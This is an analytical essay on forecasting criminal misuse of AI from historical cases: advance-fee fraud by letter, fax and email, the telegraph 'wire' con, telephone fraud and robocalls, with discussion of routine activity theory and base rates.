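# Forecasting AI misuse from the old crimes that new technologies revived

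## What it means for a technology to revive an old crime

A revived crime is one that predates a technology and grows again, or spreads to new victims, because of it. *Crime in the Archives*, from Museums of History NSW, reproduces an 1897 letter, postmarked Barcelona, in which the writer claims to be in prison and promises a third of a hidden fortune to whoever helps recover it. A century later, similar letters came from self-proclaimed Nigerian officials with millions of dollars to move abroad, and the Town of Essex's *What is a Nigerian Letter or "419" Fraud?* warned that some now came by email.

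Both are advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum now for a large promised sum that never comes. AARP, the American association for older people, follows the scheme from letters and faxes to email and social media and finds the premise unchanged. If old crimes tend to come back when communication gets cheaper, earlier returns should be some evidence of what criminals will do with artificial intelligence (AI). Judging how good that evidence is requires a few ideas from criminology and forecasting.

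### Familiar crime in a new medium

In a short 2001 article, "Virtual Criminality: Old Wine in New Bottles?" (published in Spanish as Grabosky (2019), *Criminalidad virtual*), the Australian criminologist Peter Grabosky argued that computer crime is mostly familiar crime in a new medium. He found nothing new in the motives of online offenders, who act from greed, lust, revenge, a wish for power or adventure, or the attraction of the forbidden, but people could now act on these motives more easily. For example, when ordinary investors began to trade shares online without a broker, swindlers had a new opportunity to defraud them, but they still did it by misstating what a share was worth or spreading false news to move its price. Similarly, predators now meet children in chat rooms as they did before at bus stops and in schoolyards.

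Grabosky also conceded that some forms of computer crime were new, that their efficiency might have no precedent, and that an offender could now do harm from the other side of the world. These concessions matter to a forecaster about as much as his thesis. Even if he is right about the kinds of crime, a forecaster could use the past to identify which offences to watch and still misjudge how many victims there will be. In *Proto-Spam* (The Appendix, 2013), the historian Robert Whitaker drew on old police files and likewise concluded that today's prisoner letters differ from the old ones only in how they reach people, though he also found that a typewriter had let one later swindler send more letters.

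Whether a crime is old depends on how broadly it is described. In *Future Imperfect* (2001/02), an article on preparing for future crime, Paul Ekblom repeats the British criminologist Ken Pease's remark that nobody recorded a car theft in the 1850s. Car theft is new if the offence is stealing cars and ancient if the offence is stealing. The law leans towards the broad description. Grundy, Rogerson and Pease mention in *Criminology and the crystal ball* (1998/99) that prosecutors charged early computer hackers with the unlawful abstraction of electricity. At that level of generality every crime is old, and Grabosky's claim cannot be wrong. A more useful description covers what the offender gets the victim to believe or do, and how the offender profits. Under this description the prisoner letter and the Nigerian email are the same offence, while the hacker and the electricity thief have little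 in common.

Some computer crime is still new. *Digital crime in the twenty-first century* (2001), a survey, classes some digital crimes as new only in their medium and others as wholly new kinds of illegality. British officials have since settled on two terms for this distinction. *Cyber crime* (McGuire and Dowling, 2013), a review for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, defines cyber-dependent crimes as offences that a person can commit only by using computers, networks or similar technology, such as spreading viruses, hacking, or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Cyber-enabled crimes are traditional crimes that gain scale or reach from computers but can still be committed without them. Fraud is the usual example. The Crown Prosecution Service uses the same definitions in *Cybercrime*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, last updated in June 2026.

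In 2012 Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre, received 47,980 reports of cyber-enabled fraud and 7,427 of computer misuse and extortion, according to McGuire and Dowling, so the familiar kind of crime was reported more than six times as often. The figures are shaky because the centre had not yet opened to every police force and because most victims of either kind of crime never report it.

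Cyber-enabled crimes are the obvious candidates for revival, but the two categories do not match exactly. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, cannot exist without computers, but it is also a form of extortion, which is an old crime. Whether a crime counts as old also depends on which technology is reviving it. Hacking was new when computers were, but criminals had practised it for decades before AI could help them, so hacking that grows because of AI is a revived crime too.

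### What a technology can change

Grabosky used a theory developed for street crime to explain why a medium might make a crime grow. Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, holds that a crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target come together in time and place with no capable guardian there to prevent it. The guardian can be a police officer, a neighbour or an alert bank clerk.

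Cohen and Felson took the inclination to commit crime as given. As Yar explains in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), they did not deny that social and economic conditions feed people's motives, but they held that a motive alone is not enough to produce a crime. Their theory is useful here because it implies that crime can rise without people becoming less honest, if changes in daily life bring offenders and targets together more often or take guardians away.

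For offenders, a technology mainly changes what a crime requires and how many people they can reach. Yar notes that computer networks let one person deal with thousands of others at once, so someone with very little money can do a great deal of harm. Offenders can also need less skill. The Crown Prosecution Service describes most cyber criminals as having fairly low skills and relying on online criminal markets for tools and expertise. Ekblom expanded the theory into a long set of questions to ask about any new product or policy, including whether it makes offenders expect less risk and effort and whether it helps them clear away their traces. Each victim can therefore face many more motivated offenders even if nobody's motives have changed.

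Targets become more suitable as criminals can reach more of them and transfer more of what they own remotely. For this reason, Grabosky expected internet fraud to grow along with internet commerce. For theft, Ekblom cites Ronald Clarke's work on "hot products", which thieves prefer because they are easy to hide, carry off and sell, as well as valuable and enjoyable. The target of a fraud is a person, and the corresponding qualities are presumably that the swindler can find the person, start a conversation, and get a payment that is hard to reverse.

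Distance weakens guardians most. Grabosky imagined losing money in Australia to an investment fraud run from Albania. The police in both countries would probably have more pressing cases, and his might never be seriously investigated. He expected the state, private security specialists and ordinary users to share the work of guarding, with self-defence as the first line of protection. He also saw technology strengthening guardians. Electronic messages leave lasting records, criminals' own web pages are a source of intelligence, and police officers had already posed online as thirteen-year-old girls to catch men looking for them. Technology can weaken or strengthen guardians overall, which is one reason a technology that affects a crime does not always revive it.

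Tests of routine activity theory on internet users partly support it. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) examined who in a sample of 9,161 people fell victim to six kinds of cybercrime. Visibility clearly played a role, accessibility and people's own guardianship gave varying results, and the target's value and technical protection had almost no effect. Taken at face value, this is a reason to forecast from how many people a technology exposes before looking at how rich they are. But the evidence is indirect, because the study compares individuals, and what separates victims from non-victims may differ from what makes a crime grow across a country. For example, if nearly everyone runs the same protective software, it cannot explain why some of them became victims, however much crime it prevents. Yar also raises a more basic doubt about whether a theory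 of offenders and targets meeting in time and place applies to a network where everyone is always within reach.

### The crime harvest

Routine activity theory explains a rise in crime but gives no order of events. Grundy, Rogerson and Pease, then researchers at Huddersfield, proposed one. They wrote that innovation and crime invariably go through three phases:

1. Somebody introduces an innovation and neglects its consequences for crime.
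2. Offenders reap the crime harvest, Pease's term for the rise in crime that follows.
3. Somebody retrofits a solution.

Their example is the plastic window. Early designs had the beading on the outside of the house, which burglars exploited, and manufacturers then redesigned the windows. Ekblom describes the same pattern in mobile phones, which their makers designed without thinking of crime and then had to fit with security devices. Email fraud followed the pattern too. Whitaker credits the Nigerian letters with encouraging the development of spam filters. The innovation can be very simple. Ekblom describes a borough that handed out wheeled rubbish bins and saw burglaries rise within weeks, because thieves climbed on the bins and stored their loot in them.

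A crime harvest includes both revived crimes, where the offence itself is old, and offences that nobody could have committed before the innovation. Unlike the idea of revival, the harvest model also predicts that a remedy will follow the rise in crime, so a forecaster who accepts it should not extend the early growth in a straight line. The remedy may well not last, however. Both articles liken crime and prevention to an arms race in which each side's advantage is temporary, and in Ekblom's account knowledge of what works against crime loses its value unless people keep renewing it.

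The model has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. The first is that it gives no durations, so a harvest that begins within weeks, as with the bins, fits it as well as one that begins after twenty years. The second is the word "invariably". Grundy and her colleagues say that one can identify the three phases for every innovation one can think of, from coinage to mobile phones, but the innovations that come to a criminologist's mind are likely to be the ones that criminals exploited, because people rarely write about the others. Unlike most users of such models, Grundy and her colleagues did make some predictions about the years just ahead.

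### Two ways to forecast AI misuse

Measuring how often a harvest follows an innovation requires what forecasters call a reference class and a base rate. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to the present one to forecast from. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class. Econlib (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on people with unusually good records of prediction, about whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. Good forecasters first look up how many American households own a pet, which is about 62%, and then adjust that figure for what they know about the family. Here American households are the reference class and 62% is the base rate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this starting point the outside view, and the family's particulars the inside view.

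There are far fewer cases to count for crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gathers five earlier communication technologies and finds that advance-fee fraud grew after four of them. The base rate is 80%, but adding one technology after which fraud did not grow would lower it to 67%, and someone could fairly dispute whether the fax machine and email should count separately. Unlike the 62%, which is based on millions of households, a figure from five technologies is closer to a considered opinion. It still has some use, because it gives the forecaster a starting point and lets critics see exactly which cases to argue about.

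A history-based forecast starts from what happened to known crimes when earlier technologies arrived. A forecaster would ask which frauds grew after the telephone, what had held them back before, and whether AI removes a similar obstacle. An imagined-threat forecast starts from what a technology could make possible. Usually a group of experts lists the conceivable crimes and ranks them by the harm they might do or by how hard they would be to stop.

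Each approach has a blind spot. Ekblom warned that predictions from past trends tend to be very general, such as "expect more property crime", and that they fail when inventive people find an opening with no precedent. His answer was to "think thief", or look at a new product the way an offender would. But imagination can produce crimes that are possible and frightening yet of no interest to actual criminals, who have cheaper ways to make money. In practice people combine the two. Grundy and her colleagues wanted a mixture of experience, evidence and creative imagination, and their project extrapolated trends from a national crime survey while also questioning experts. Separating the approaches is still worthwhile, because otherwise nobody can tell which one to credit when a mixed forecast comes true.

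For this purpose, one forecast is better than another if it foresaw more of what happened, raised fewer false alarms, and came closer on size and timing. These have to be judged together, because a forecaster could miss nothing by listing every possible crime, or raise no false alarms by predicting nothing. Suppose a forecast lists twenty threats, five of which come about, and criminals also do five things that were not on the list. The forecast foresaw half of what happened, and three quarters of its warnings were false alarms. Ekblom observed that missed threats and false alarms can both do harm, so both numbers are needed. Size and timing matter because a forecast that fraud "will increase", with no amount or date, can never turn out wrong and doesn't help a bank or a police force decide what to do first.

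Grundy and her colleagues thought that the best prediction of a crime is one that fails because somebody acted on it in time. Such a prediction is hard to score because it looks just like a false alarm. The only way to tell the two apart is to find out whether anyone took precautions after the warning, and whether the crime grew where nobody did.

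## Gathering the cases: fraud by letter, fax and email

A base rate is only as good as the cases behind it. An anecdote about an old swindle turning up in a new medium isn't yet a case, because it leaves out whether the swindle became more common and what happened afterwards. For each technology, a forecaster should fill in the same five fields:

- **The crime before the technology:** who committed it, against whom, how often and for how much.
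- **The change:** what became cheaper, faster or possible, and when.
- **The growth:** evidence that offences or losses rose, or reached new kinds of victim, after the change.
- **The remedy:** what governments, companies and victims did, and how long they took.
- **The end or persistence:** whether the crime died out, shrank, moved or carried on.

Each entry needs a date and a source. Where nobody counted the cases, the entry should be "no count", because readers can't tell a guess from a measured figure in a table. The growth field is the hardest to fill honestly, because one swindler's letters prove that a crime existed but aren't evidence that it grew.

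Advance-fee fraud is a good first case because swindlers have used letters, faxes and emails to commit it, and because old police files and counts of seized mail survive.

### How old is the Spanish Prisoner?

The fraud can be carried out in person. *Nigerian Advance Fee Fraud* (Smith, Holmes and Kaufmann, 1999), a paper for the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes a Sydney man of the 1840s, Mick Bell, who persuaded a wealthy Mr Monies to finance the smuggling of £20,000 worth of imaginary goods on an imaginary ship. Bell received some money and clothes on account and was then jailed for two months. Letters let swindlers try the same thing on strangers in other countries. The best-known such letter is the prisoner letter, usually called the Spanish Prisoner.

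Popular accounts disagree about the swindle's age. The blog Simanaitis Says (2017) dates it to 1588, and the Denver Public Library dates it to the late 1600s. Auger's *Only the Technology Has Changed*, a short piece for a local archive in Alberta, puts the first letters in the time of Sir Francis Drake and credits the British National Archives. But Robert Whitaker, who worked through the Foreign Office and Metropolitan Police files in those archives for his article in The Appendix, traces the swindle in Britain only as far back as the Peninsular War of 1808–14. He says "at least", so an older letter may exist, but nobody who repeats the sixteenth-century date seems to have produced one.

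The earliest detailed account is in Vidocq's *Mémoires*, which Eugène-François Vidocq, a convict who became head of the Paris detective police, began to publish in 1828. He describes a fraud that fellow inmates were running in 1797 at Bicêtre, a prison near Paris. New arrivals supplied the addresses of rich people in their home provinces, and the swindlers wrote to them posing as the valet of a marquis who had fled the Revolution. The letters said that while soldiers were chasing the pair, the valet had thrown a casket of gold and diamonds into a pond near the recipient's home. The valet was now ill in prison and could not pay his lawyer, so he asked the recipient to fetch the casket and send him part of the money.

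Anyone who agreed got a second letter, in which the valet said that he had pawned his trunk with the map in its false bottom and needed a modest sum to redeem it. According to Vidocq, twenty of every hundred such letters brought a reply, and some victims sent as much as 1,200 or 1,500 francs. Some travelled to Bicêtre to collect the map in person. The prison staff had to cooperate, since the replies passed through their hands. The head jailer thought prisoners with a business to run spent more on food and drink and thought less about escaping.

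Vidocq's details may be unreliable, because he was writing three decades after the events, hired writers reworked his text, and twenty in a hundred is a suspiciously round number. Still, the book is firm evidence that people knew the full scheme by 1828. The slang name he gives for the letters, "letters from Jerusalem", suggests that the scheme was already routine among prisoners. Although the captive is in France and the treasure is in a pond, the victim believes the same thing and pays for the same reason as in the Spanish version, so it is the same offence.

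The first field should therefore read "described in 1828, as practised in 1797", and a forecaster should leave out 1588 unless someone finds a document to support it. The date matters a little, because an origin in the 1580s would mean the fraud had survived changes in communication for two more centuries, making it look more durable than the evidence shows.

### The letters of the 1900s

By the later nineteenth century the letters were an international business. Strange History (2015) reproduces a newspaper report from December 1874 about near-identical letters in French, Spanish and German circulating across Europe. The writers usually wanted four or five hundred francs, and the Swiss government had printed a warning in its official gazette. In Britain, Whitaker finds a wave every twenty years or so, as swindlers set their stories in each of Spain's civil wars. Many of the supposed prisoners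 were probably writing from England. Simanaitis Says quotes an 1898 New York Times article on the swindle headlined "An Old Swindle Revived".

The police files are fullest for the years after 1900, when Whitaker sees a notable surge. In 1905 a "Luis Ramos" wrote to Paul Webb, a shopkeeper in Sloane Street, London. Ramos claimed he had left £37,000 in an English bank and that the receipt was in a secret drawer in his luggage, which the Spanish authorities had confiscated. He begged Webb to protect his fourteen-year-old daughter and not to alert any officials. A "prison chaplain" then took over the correspondence in different handwriting. After a month of silence, the chaplain reported that Ramos was dead and enclosed a will, a death certificate and a newspaper notice. He asked for money, £59, for the first time in this last letter.

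Webb went to the police, perhaps partly because Ramos had earlier sent him a letter meant for a Mr McGill. Other people paid. Margaret McAllister, in Scotland, sent the same chaplain a cheque for £60 and heard nothing more. A couple named Vooght, in north London, received a request for £200 from another prisoner's chaplain, who later lowered it to £115. Mrs Vooght sent the £115, and he then asked for £35 more.

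Whitaker writes that half of Ramos's letters found willing victims. Police files can't establish that rate, because people who threw the letter on the fire left no trace in them and, as he notes, victims often kept quiet out of embarrassment. The files are also weak evidence of the surge, since they can grow when the police start to take an interest. There is some independent support for the surge in a New Zealand newspaper from April 1905, reproduced in Papers Past's *A Spanish Swindle*. It reported that British consular officials in Spain had sent a warning about a gang to the government in Wellington. Officials would hardly have sent a warning that far over a handful of letters, but nobody counted the letters.

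Whitaker attributes the surge to easier and more reliable communication across borders, and to the recent Spanish-American War, which made the story believable. He also pointed to the forged documents in an interview for *Spanish Prisoner*, a WQXR radio feature. Communication technology was only one of several changes at about the same time.

The authorities could do little against the fraud. A sergeant told Mrs Vooght that the police could only forward her papers to the British ambassador in Madrid. The embassy passed such complaints to the Spanish authorities, but warned that the people living at the addresses were often innocent and that the swindlers carried on under new names. Police did better when they reached victims before they sent money. The Spanish ambassador in London once gave them a list of targets, which they used to stop at least one fraud, against a cycle dealer who had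 already sent a willing reply. In 1910 a newspaper employee noticed some odd classified advertisements that turned out to be replies to prisoner letters. The police then put up warnings in post offices across the country, but the letters kept coming.

The fraud later moved to Mexico City, where in the 1930s and 1940s a "Vincente Olivier" wrote to dozens of prominent Britons. Auger also reproduces a 1947 item from an Alberta newspaper about the "Mexican Prisoner". Olivier had a typewriter and *Who's Who*, a directory of eminent people that had printed short biographies since 1897. Ramos had written to several men who were already dead, a mistake the directory helped Olivier avoid. Olivier sent more letters than Ramos, but he wrote them more hastily and seldom included forged documents.

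### Nigerian letters and faxes

It is not clear when Nigerian swindlers took up the scheme. Caslon Analytics' *419 Advance Fee Scam* places the first letters in the 1970s, when small businesses abroad received offers of a share in Nigeria's new oil wealth. Smith and colleagues connect the fraud to the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, which cut living standards in oil-dependent Nigeria. Both may be right if a small trade in the 1970s became a large one a decade later. The name "419 fraud" comes from the section of Nigeria's criminal code that prosecutors used against the scheme.

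The writer typically claimed to be an official or businessman with US$20–40 million to move out of the country, and offered the recipient up to 40% for the use of a bank account. The writer then asked the victim to cover taxes, audit fees, insurance and bribes, which could total US$50,000. Some victims paid for years. Others received a letter months later, supposedly from the Nigerian authorities, saying their money had been found and would be returned for a further fee.

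The best evidence of volume comes from seized mail. American postal officials seized 2.3 million letters at New York's JFK airport in three months of 1998, according to *A Brief History of the Internet's Favorite Scam*, an extract from Brunton's history of spam. Smith and colleagues report that Australia Post confiscated 4.5 tonnes of letters (about 1.8 million items) in Sydney alone between August and November 1998.

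The Sydney figures don't fit together very well. They imply that each letter weighed 2.5 grams, but a single sheet of ordinary office paper weighs about 5. Either the letters were on very thin paper or an estimate was off. At a more normal 10 grams per letter, there would have been about 450,000 of them. That is still enough letters for one city in four months to support the conclusion that the fraud was an industry, but the 1.8 million figure is too uncertain for a forecaster to use as a hard number.

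The number of letters seized also depends on who is looking. The Australian Federal Police collected some 250,000 letters over two years, a monthly rate about one-fortieth of Australia Post's. Both large seizures date from 1998. Without comparable figures from 1985 or 1990, they show that the fraud was big but not how fast it had grown.

The only series that covers several years comes from the Nigerian police, who received 14,378 reports of obtaining property by false pretences between 1987 and 1993. Smith and colleagues give the increase over the period as only 5.87%. But the series probably doesn't measure the frauds sent abroad by letter and fax, because the offence covers every kind of false pretence, including frauds by Nigerians on other Nigerians, and victims abroad had little reason to complain to the Nigerian police.

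The usual estimate of losses is the US Secret Service's figure of US$5 billion worldwide since 1989, or about half a billion a year. Smith and colleagues repeat it without explaining how the Secret Service reached it. A few enormous cases must make up a good part of any such total. According to Brunton, a banker named Nelson Sakaguchi transferred $242 million out of Brazil's Banco Noroeste between 1995 and 1997 for a share in an airport that did not exist. That one case would account for nearly 5% of the Secret Service's ten-year total. An American businessman, James Adler, paid $5.6 million and then sued the Nigerian government unsuccessfully to recover it.

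New technology does not easily explain the growth, because the millions of letters in 1998 travelled by post, which was already available to the swindlers of 1905. Smith et al. and Brunton describe mostly economic and political changes: falling incomes in Nigeria, a reputation for corruption that made the story plausible, and counterfeit stamps that made the mailing almost free.

The fax machine played a smaller part. In the frauds that Smith and colleagues describe, swindlers made the first approach by letter or, later, email, and used faxes and telephone calls to work on people who had answered. In November 1994, for example, a fax from a supposed company of assassins demanded US$35,000 from one victim within ninety-six hours. There seems to be no count of the faxes sent. Listing the fax machine as a technology that revived advance-fee fraud would overstate the evidence. A fair entry in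 the second field would be "economic collapse and counterfeit postage, with some help from the fax".

Governments took about a decade to respond seriously. A Nigerian decree that took effect in April 1995 set prison terms of up to ten years without the option of a fine, covered frauds on victims in any country, and made the victim's receipt of a letter evidence of an attempted crime. The government also ended public access to international dialling and closed telephone bureaus that swindlers had used. Britain prosecuted 111 people in 1997, and the US Secret Service helped Nigerian police arrest fifty in April 1998.

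Convictions were still few for the size of the trade. Swindlers often got the original documents back from their victims, and victims were afraid to testify because they had agreed to help with something that looked illegal. By 1999 offenders were moving to Benin, Ghana, Cameroon and other countries where the scheme was less notorious. Swindlers were still using the post heavily in 2002, four years after the big seizures. According to Caslon Analytics, the US Department of Justice obtained a court order that year to open all mail from Nigeria passing through JFK, and about 70% of it contained scam offers.

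### The move to email

Email was still new to this kind of fraud when Smith and colleagues wrote in 1999. They expected it to let swindlers hide their identity and reach many more people, and they described an early example from a Zairean in Benin who claimed to have two suitcases containing US$10 million. In the established business that Brunton describes, young men in internet cafés, paying 70 cents an hour or $2 for a whole night, sent out stories from shared templates and updated them from the news. When somebody answered, they passed the victim to a smaller group of bosses who had the forged stationery and the money to stage meetings overseas.

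Email also removed one of the remedies. Postal officials had seized the letters largely because the stamps were counterfeit, which they could check without reading the letters, but emails have no stamps. Filters eventually did a similar job, but they had to rely on a message's content or sender, and a swindler could change both.

The growth field for email is empty because no count of early 419 emails exists to compare with the seized letters. Brunton explains that replies are hard to estimate because few victims report the fraud. He also warns against judging by Nigeria's reputation, since most spam of all kinds came from the United States. Email almost certainly carried more of these messages than the post ever did, because it cost so much less to send, but seizures and anecdotes cannot show whether more people lost money. The largest loss Brunton mentions, the Banco Noroeste fraud, dates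 from before email was common.

The last field is easier to fill. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 7,762 complaints of advance-fee fraud for 2025, with losses of about $156 million, so the crime has persisted for well over two centuries since Bicêtre. These losses are lower than the half a billion dollars a year estimated for the 1990s, but they don't show a decline, because the older figure is a worldwide estimate of unknown method. The newer one covers only people who complained to one American agency, which files romance and investment frauds separately even when they charge victims rising fees.

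### What stayed the same and what changed

The story has hardly changed. In every version, someone cannot reach their fortune because of war, prison or politics, and has chosen the recipient to help. A respectable third party vouches for the story. This is a lawyer in the Bicêtre letters, a chaplain in the Ramos letters, and a firm of solicitors or a central bank in the Nigerian ones.

The fees still come late and keep growing. Secrecy is constant too, though the reason for it varies. Vidocq's inmates wrote to men known to be loyal to the old regime, who had reason to be discreet under the Republic. Ramos said that publicity would endanger his daughter. The Nigerian letters made the victim an accomplice. This is probably the strongest reason, because it also keeps victims quiet after they lose their money.

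The cost of postage changed most. Fraudsters first paid full price, then used counterfeit stamps, and with email paid only the internet café. As postage got cheaper, they reached more people. Their supply of names also grew, from prisoners' gossip to *Who's Who* and then to telephone and email directories. Victims first sent money to a prison, later paid by cheque, and then by international bank transfer, and the sums rose from about £60 to tens of thousands of dollars.

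Swindlers were already writing in three languages in 1874, and it is unclear whether email widened the range. Stilted English appears in these frauds from Ramos's time to that of the internet cafés.

The fraud grew at least twice before email, for partly different reasons each time. The table gives each episode its own column to show what caused each rise.

| Field | Prisoner letters, 1900s | Nigerian letters and faxes, 1980s–1990s | Email, from the late 1990s |
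|---|---|---|---|
| Crime before | Same scheme at Bicêtre in 1797; letters across Europe by 1874 | Prisoner letters from Spain, then Mexico, into the 1940s | Letters by the million in 1998 |
| Change | Easier post between countries; war in Cuba | Fall in oil income; counterfeit stamps; fax for follow-up | Almost free messages from senders who are harder to trace |
| Growth | Surge in British police files; no count | 2.3 million letters seized at JFK in three months of 1998; no earlier count | Near-certain for messages; no count of messages or victims |
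| Remedy | Embassy complaints; post-office warnings from 1910 | Decree of 1995; mail seizures; few convictions | Spam filters; public warnings |
| End or persistence | Continued, and moved to Mexico by the 1930s | Still common in the post in 2002; offenders spread to nearby countries | 7,762 complaints to the FBI for 2025 |

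## Gathering the cases: the telegraph, the telephone and the robocall

The letter and email frauds used new technology to tell an old story to more people. In the telegraph frauds, swindlers built the story around the technology itself. Telephone salesrooms, robocalls and the scam compounds of Southeast Asia came later and used the network in other ways, so the four entries differ greatly even though they share the same five fields.

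### The wire

In the 1890s New Yorkers could bet on horse races in "poolrooms", betting rooms away from the track that received the results by telegraph. According to the magazine American Heritage, a bookmakers' association paid each track $1,000 a day for racing news. When one club quadrupled its price in 1891, the bookmakers tried to smuggle the news out instead. A telegraph operator who held back a result for a few minutes could let a friend bet on a horse that had already won. *Anatomy Of A Con*, a local-history site's retelling of a 1912 Washington Post feature, reports that a few people made good money this way until new procedures stopped them. Swindlers then began taking money from people by pretending they could do it.

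"The wire" was a confidence game, a fraud that works by first winning the victim's trust, often over several staged meetings. The victim met a supposedly disgruntled Western Union employee who claimed he could delay horse-racing results and needed somebody to place the bets. CrimeReads' *The Evolution and Art of the Big Con* explains that the telegraph office and the betting room were both fake. The victim won a small test bet, came back with far more money and lost it through a "misunderstanding". In one version, the operator protested that by "place" he had meant the horse would come second, and that the victim had foolishly backed it to win. Some victims went back for another try.

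John Felix, who sold musical instruments in New York, lost $50,000 in February 1905 to a con known as the wire. About fifteen men posed as busy telegraph operators one afternoon and as millionaire gamblers the next. The swindlers spent roughly $600 on the scheme.

The best guide to the swindles that came before the wire is *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940). David Maurer was a linguist who learned confidence men's methods while studying their slang. He describes earlier swindlers who played rigged card games for whatever the victim was carrying, and were content with $25 to $200. Others staged fixed prize fights. The victim heard that one boxer had agreed to lose, bet heavily on the other, and then saw his own boxer apparently drop dead in the ring. The wire used the same deception with a telegraph in place of the boxers. In both cases the victim believed he had joined a fix that could not fail,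 and the swindler kept the stake. Judged by what the victim believes and how the offender profits, the wire is an old offence.

Maurer credits the enormous growth in the sums taken to two changes in how swindlers organised their work, so the telegraph probably wasn't the main cause. One was the "big store", a fake gambling club or broker's office, which he traces to a shop that a gambler named Ben Marks opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, to lure customers into a card game. The other was sending victims home to fetch more money. Swindlers could take large sums without a telegraph. Maurer reports a $50,000 loss in a fixed-fight swindle from around 1902, when $5,000 was still an exceptional haul.

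Nobody counted the victims. Confidence men and police officials agreed that roughly 90% never complained, according to Maurer, but neither group could have known. Physical evidence is also easy to misread. In 1915 workmen in Denver found a deserted wire room with elaborate false wiring, torn-up betting tickets and records of a payroll that included two telegraph operators. The gang had worked there for four months. A local newspaper took a slip marked $140,021 as a sign of how much money had changed hands, but most of the betting in such a room was make-believe, so the slip is weak evidence of losses. The growth field should read "much larger takings per victim; no count of victims".

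The law was slow to respond. New York's courts had held that a person who handed over money for a dishonest purpose could not be the victim of larceny. A jury convicted one of the swindlers, but the courts discharged him because Felix had thought he was cheating a bookmaker. The legislature then changed the penal code. The loophole must have encouraged swindlers to work in New York, and a forecaster who credited the telegraph with all of the wire's success there would miss this.

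The wire seems to have faded by 1940. Maurer writes that only two of the three big confidence games were still in wide use, and he describes the two other than the wire as the modern ones. In the 1999 edition's introduction, Luc Sante attributes both the rise and the decline of these games to changing technology, because they needed news to travel slowly enough for a delay to be believable. That is plausible, but Sante also dates their golden age to the decades before the Depression, which left fewer prosperous victims.

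The telegraph gave the swindlers a secret that outsiders could believe in, because the trick had once been real. It hardly helped them reach anyone, since they still met their victims in person. A forecaster who asked only what the telegraph allowed criminals to do would have expected them to exploit delayed results, but would have missed the more lucrative business of selling fake ones.

### Telephone salesrooms

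The telephone helped swindlers reach people. By the 1920s, dishonest brokers were selling worthless shares over the telephone, and in the 1980s and 1990s rooms full of salespeople offered bogus investments, prizes and holidays to strangers across the United States. Cheaper long-distance calls probably helped, as did credit cards, which let victims pay before hanging up.

When Congress passed the *Telemarketing and Consumer Fraud and Abuse Prevention Act* in 1994, it found that telephone sellers could work across state lines without meeting the customer and could easily move from state to state. It also found that telemarketing fraud had become too large a problem for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, to handle, and that consumers and others were losing an estimated $40 billion a year to it.

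The $40 billion figure doesn't belong in the growth field, though it is the one a forecaster is most likely to copy there. It is a single estimate with no earlier figure for comparison, and the act gives no method. It would also mean an average loss of about $400 a year per American household, which is hard to believe. It is better read as evidence of how seriously Congress took the problem.

Congress had already restricted automatic dialling machines, recorded voices and unsolicited advertising by telephone and fax in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law mostly dealt with nuisance, but the 1994 act told the FTC to write rules against deceptive telephone selling and let state officials enforce them in federal court. Another act that year, which the Congressional Research Service (2004) lists among the telemarketing laws, lengthened sentences for swindlers, especially those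 who preyed on older people.

There seem to be no consistent figures for losses or victims before and after these laws, so nobody can say how well they worked. The "end or persistence" field is easier to fill in, because telephone fraud continued. But a salesroom had to pay somebody to make each call, which limited how many people it could try to defraud.

### Robocalls

A robocall uses a machine to dial the number and a recorded or artificial voice to deliver the message. Many are legal, such as a school's notice that it is closing for snow. The equipment is older than the problem, since Congress was already regulating it in 1991. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025), the later arrival of internet telephony let callers make more calls cheaply from anywhere in the world and easily "spoof" a call, or fake the number on the recipient's screen. Callers therefore paid less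 per call and ran less risk of being found. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that about 90% of all robocalls appear to start inside the United States, but a large share of the illegal ones, and perhaps most, start abroad.

The FTC received about 63,000 complaints a month about illegal robocalls in late 2009 and more than 375,000 a month in the 2017 fiscal year. This is the best evidence of revival for any of the frauds so far, because one agency collected both figures. But people may complain more as a problem becomes notorious, and the figures don't separate fraud from illegal calls selling real products.

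Complaints and calls can be compared from 2021 onward. The yearly complaint figures below come from the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). The call figures are estimates by YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, and include legal robocalls. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives the totals for 2024 and 2025 and a range for the past five years. The call figures for 2019 and 2020 come from a blog by ScamVerify, another vendor, and appear to be YouMail's.

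| Year | Robocall complaints to the FTC (year to September) | All robocalls, Telecompetitor and ScamVerify (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not in the series | 58.5 billion |
| 2020 | not in the series | 45.9 billion |
| 2021 | 3,427,949 | about 50–55 billion |
| 2022 | 1,844,210 | about 50–55 billion |
| 2023 | 1,157,748 | about 50–55 billion |
| 2024 | 1,099,229 | 52.8 billion |
| 2025 | 1,601,611 | 52.5 billion |

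The most recent total, from YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), is lower, at 48.7 billion robocalls for the twelve months to June 2026.

Between 2021 and 2024 complaints fell by about two thirds while the number of calls barely moved. In 2025 complaints rose by 46% and calls fell slightly. Roughly one robocall in 48,000 led to a complaint in 2024, and one in 33,000 in 2025. Complaints therefore measure something other than the number of calls, perhaps how many get past the blocking software, how convincing or annoying they are, or whether people still think complaining is worthwhile. YouMail's call totals would not reveal such changes, and a forecaster who had only the complaints would wrongly conclude that robocalls collapsed after 2021.

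Sources also label the same figure differently. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*, reports that Americans received 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to them. ScamVerify gives 29.6 billion as the number of unwanted phone calls, excluding texts, and reports a rise of 15.6% in a year. Its table also lists 58.5 billion for 2019, so robocalls appear to have halved, but the two figures almost certainly count different things.

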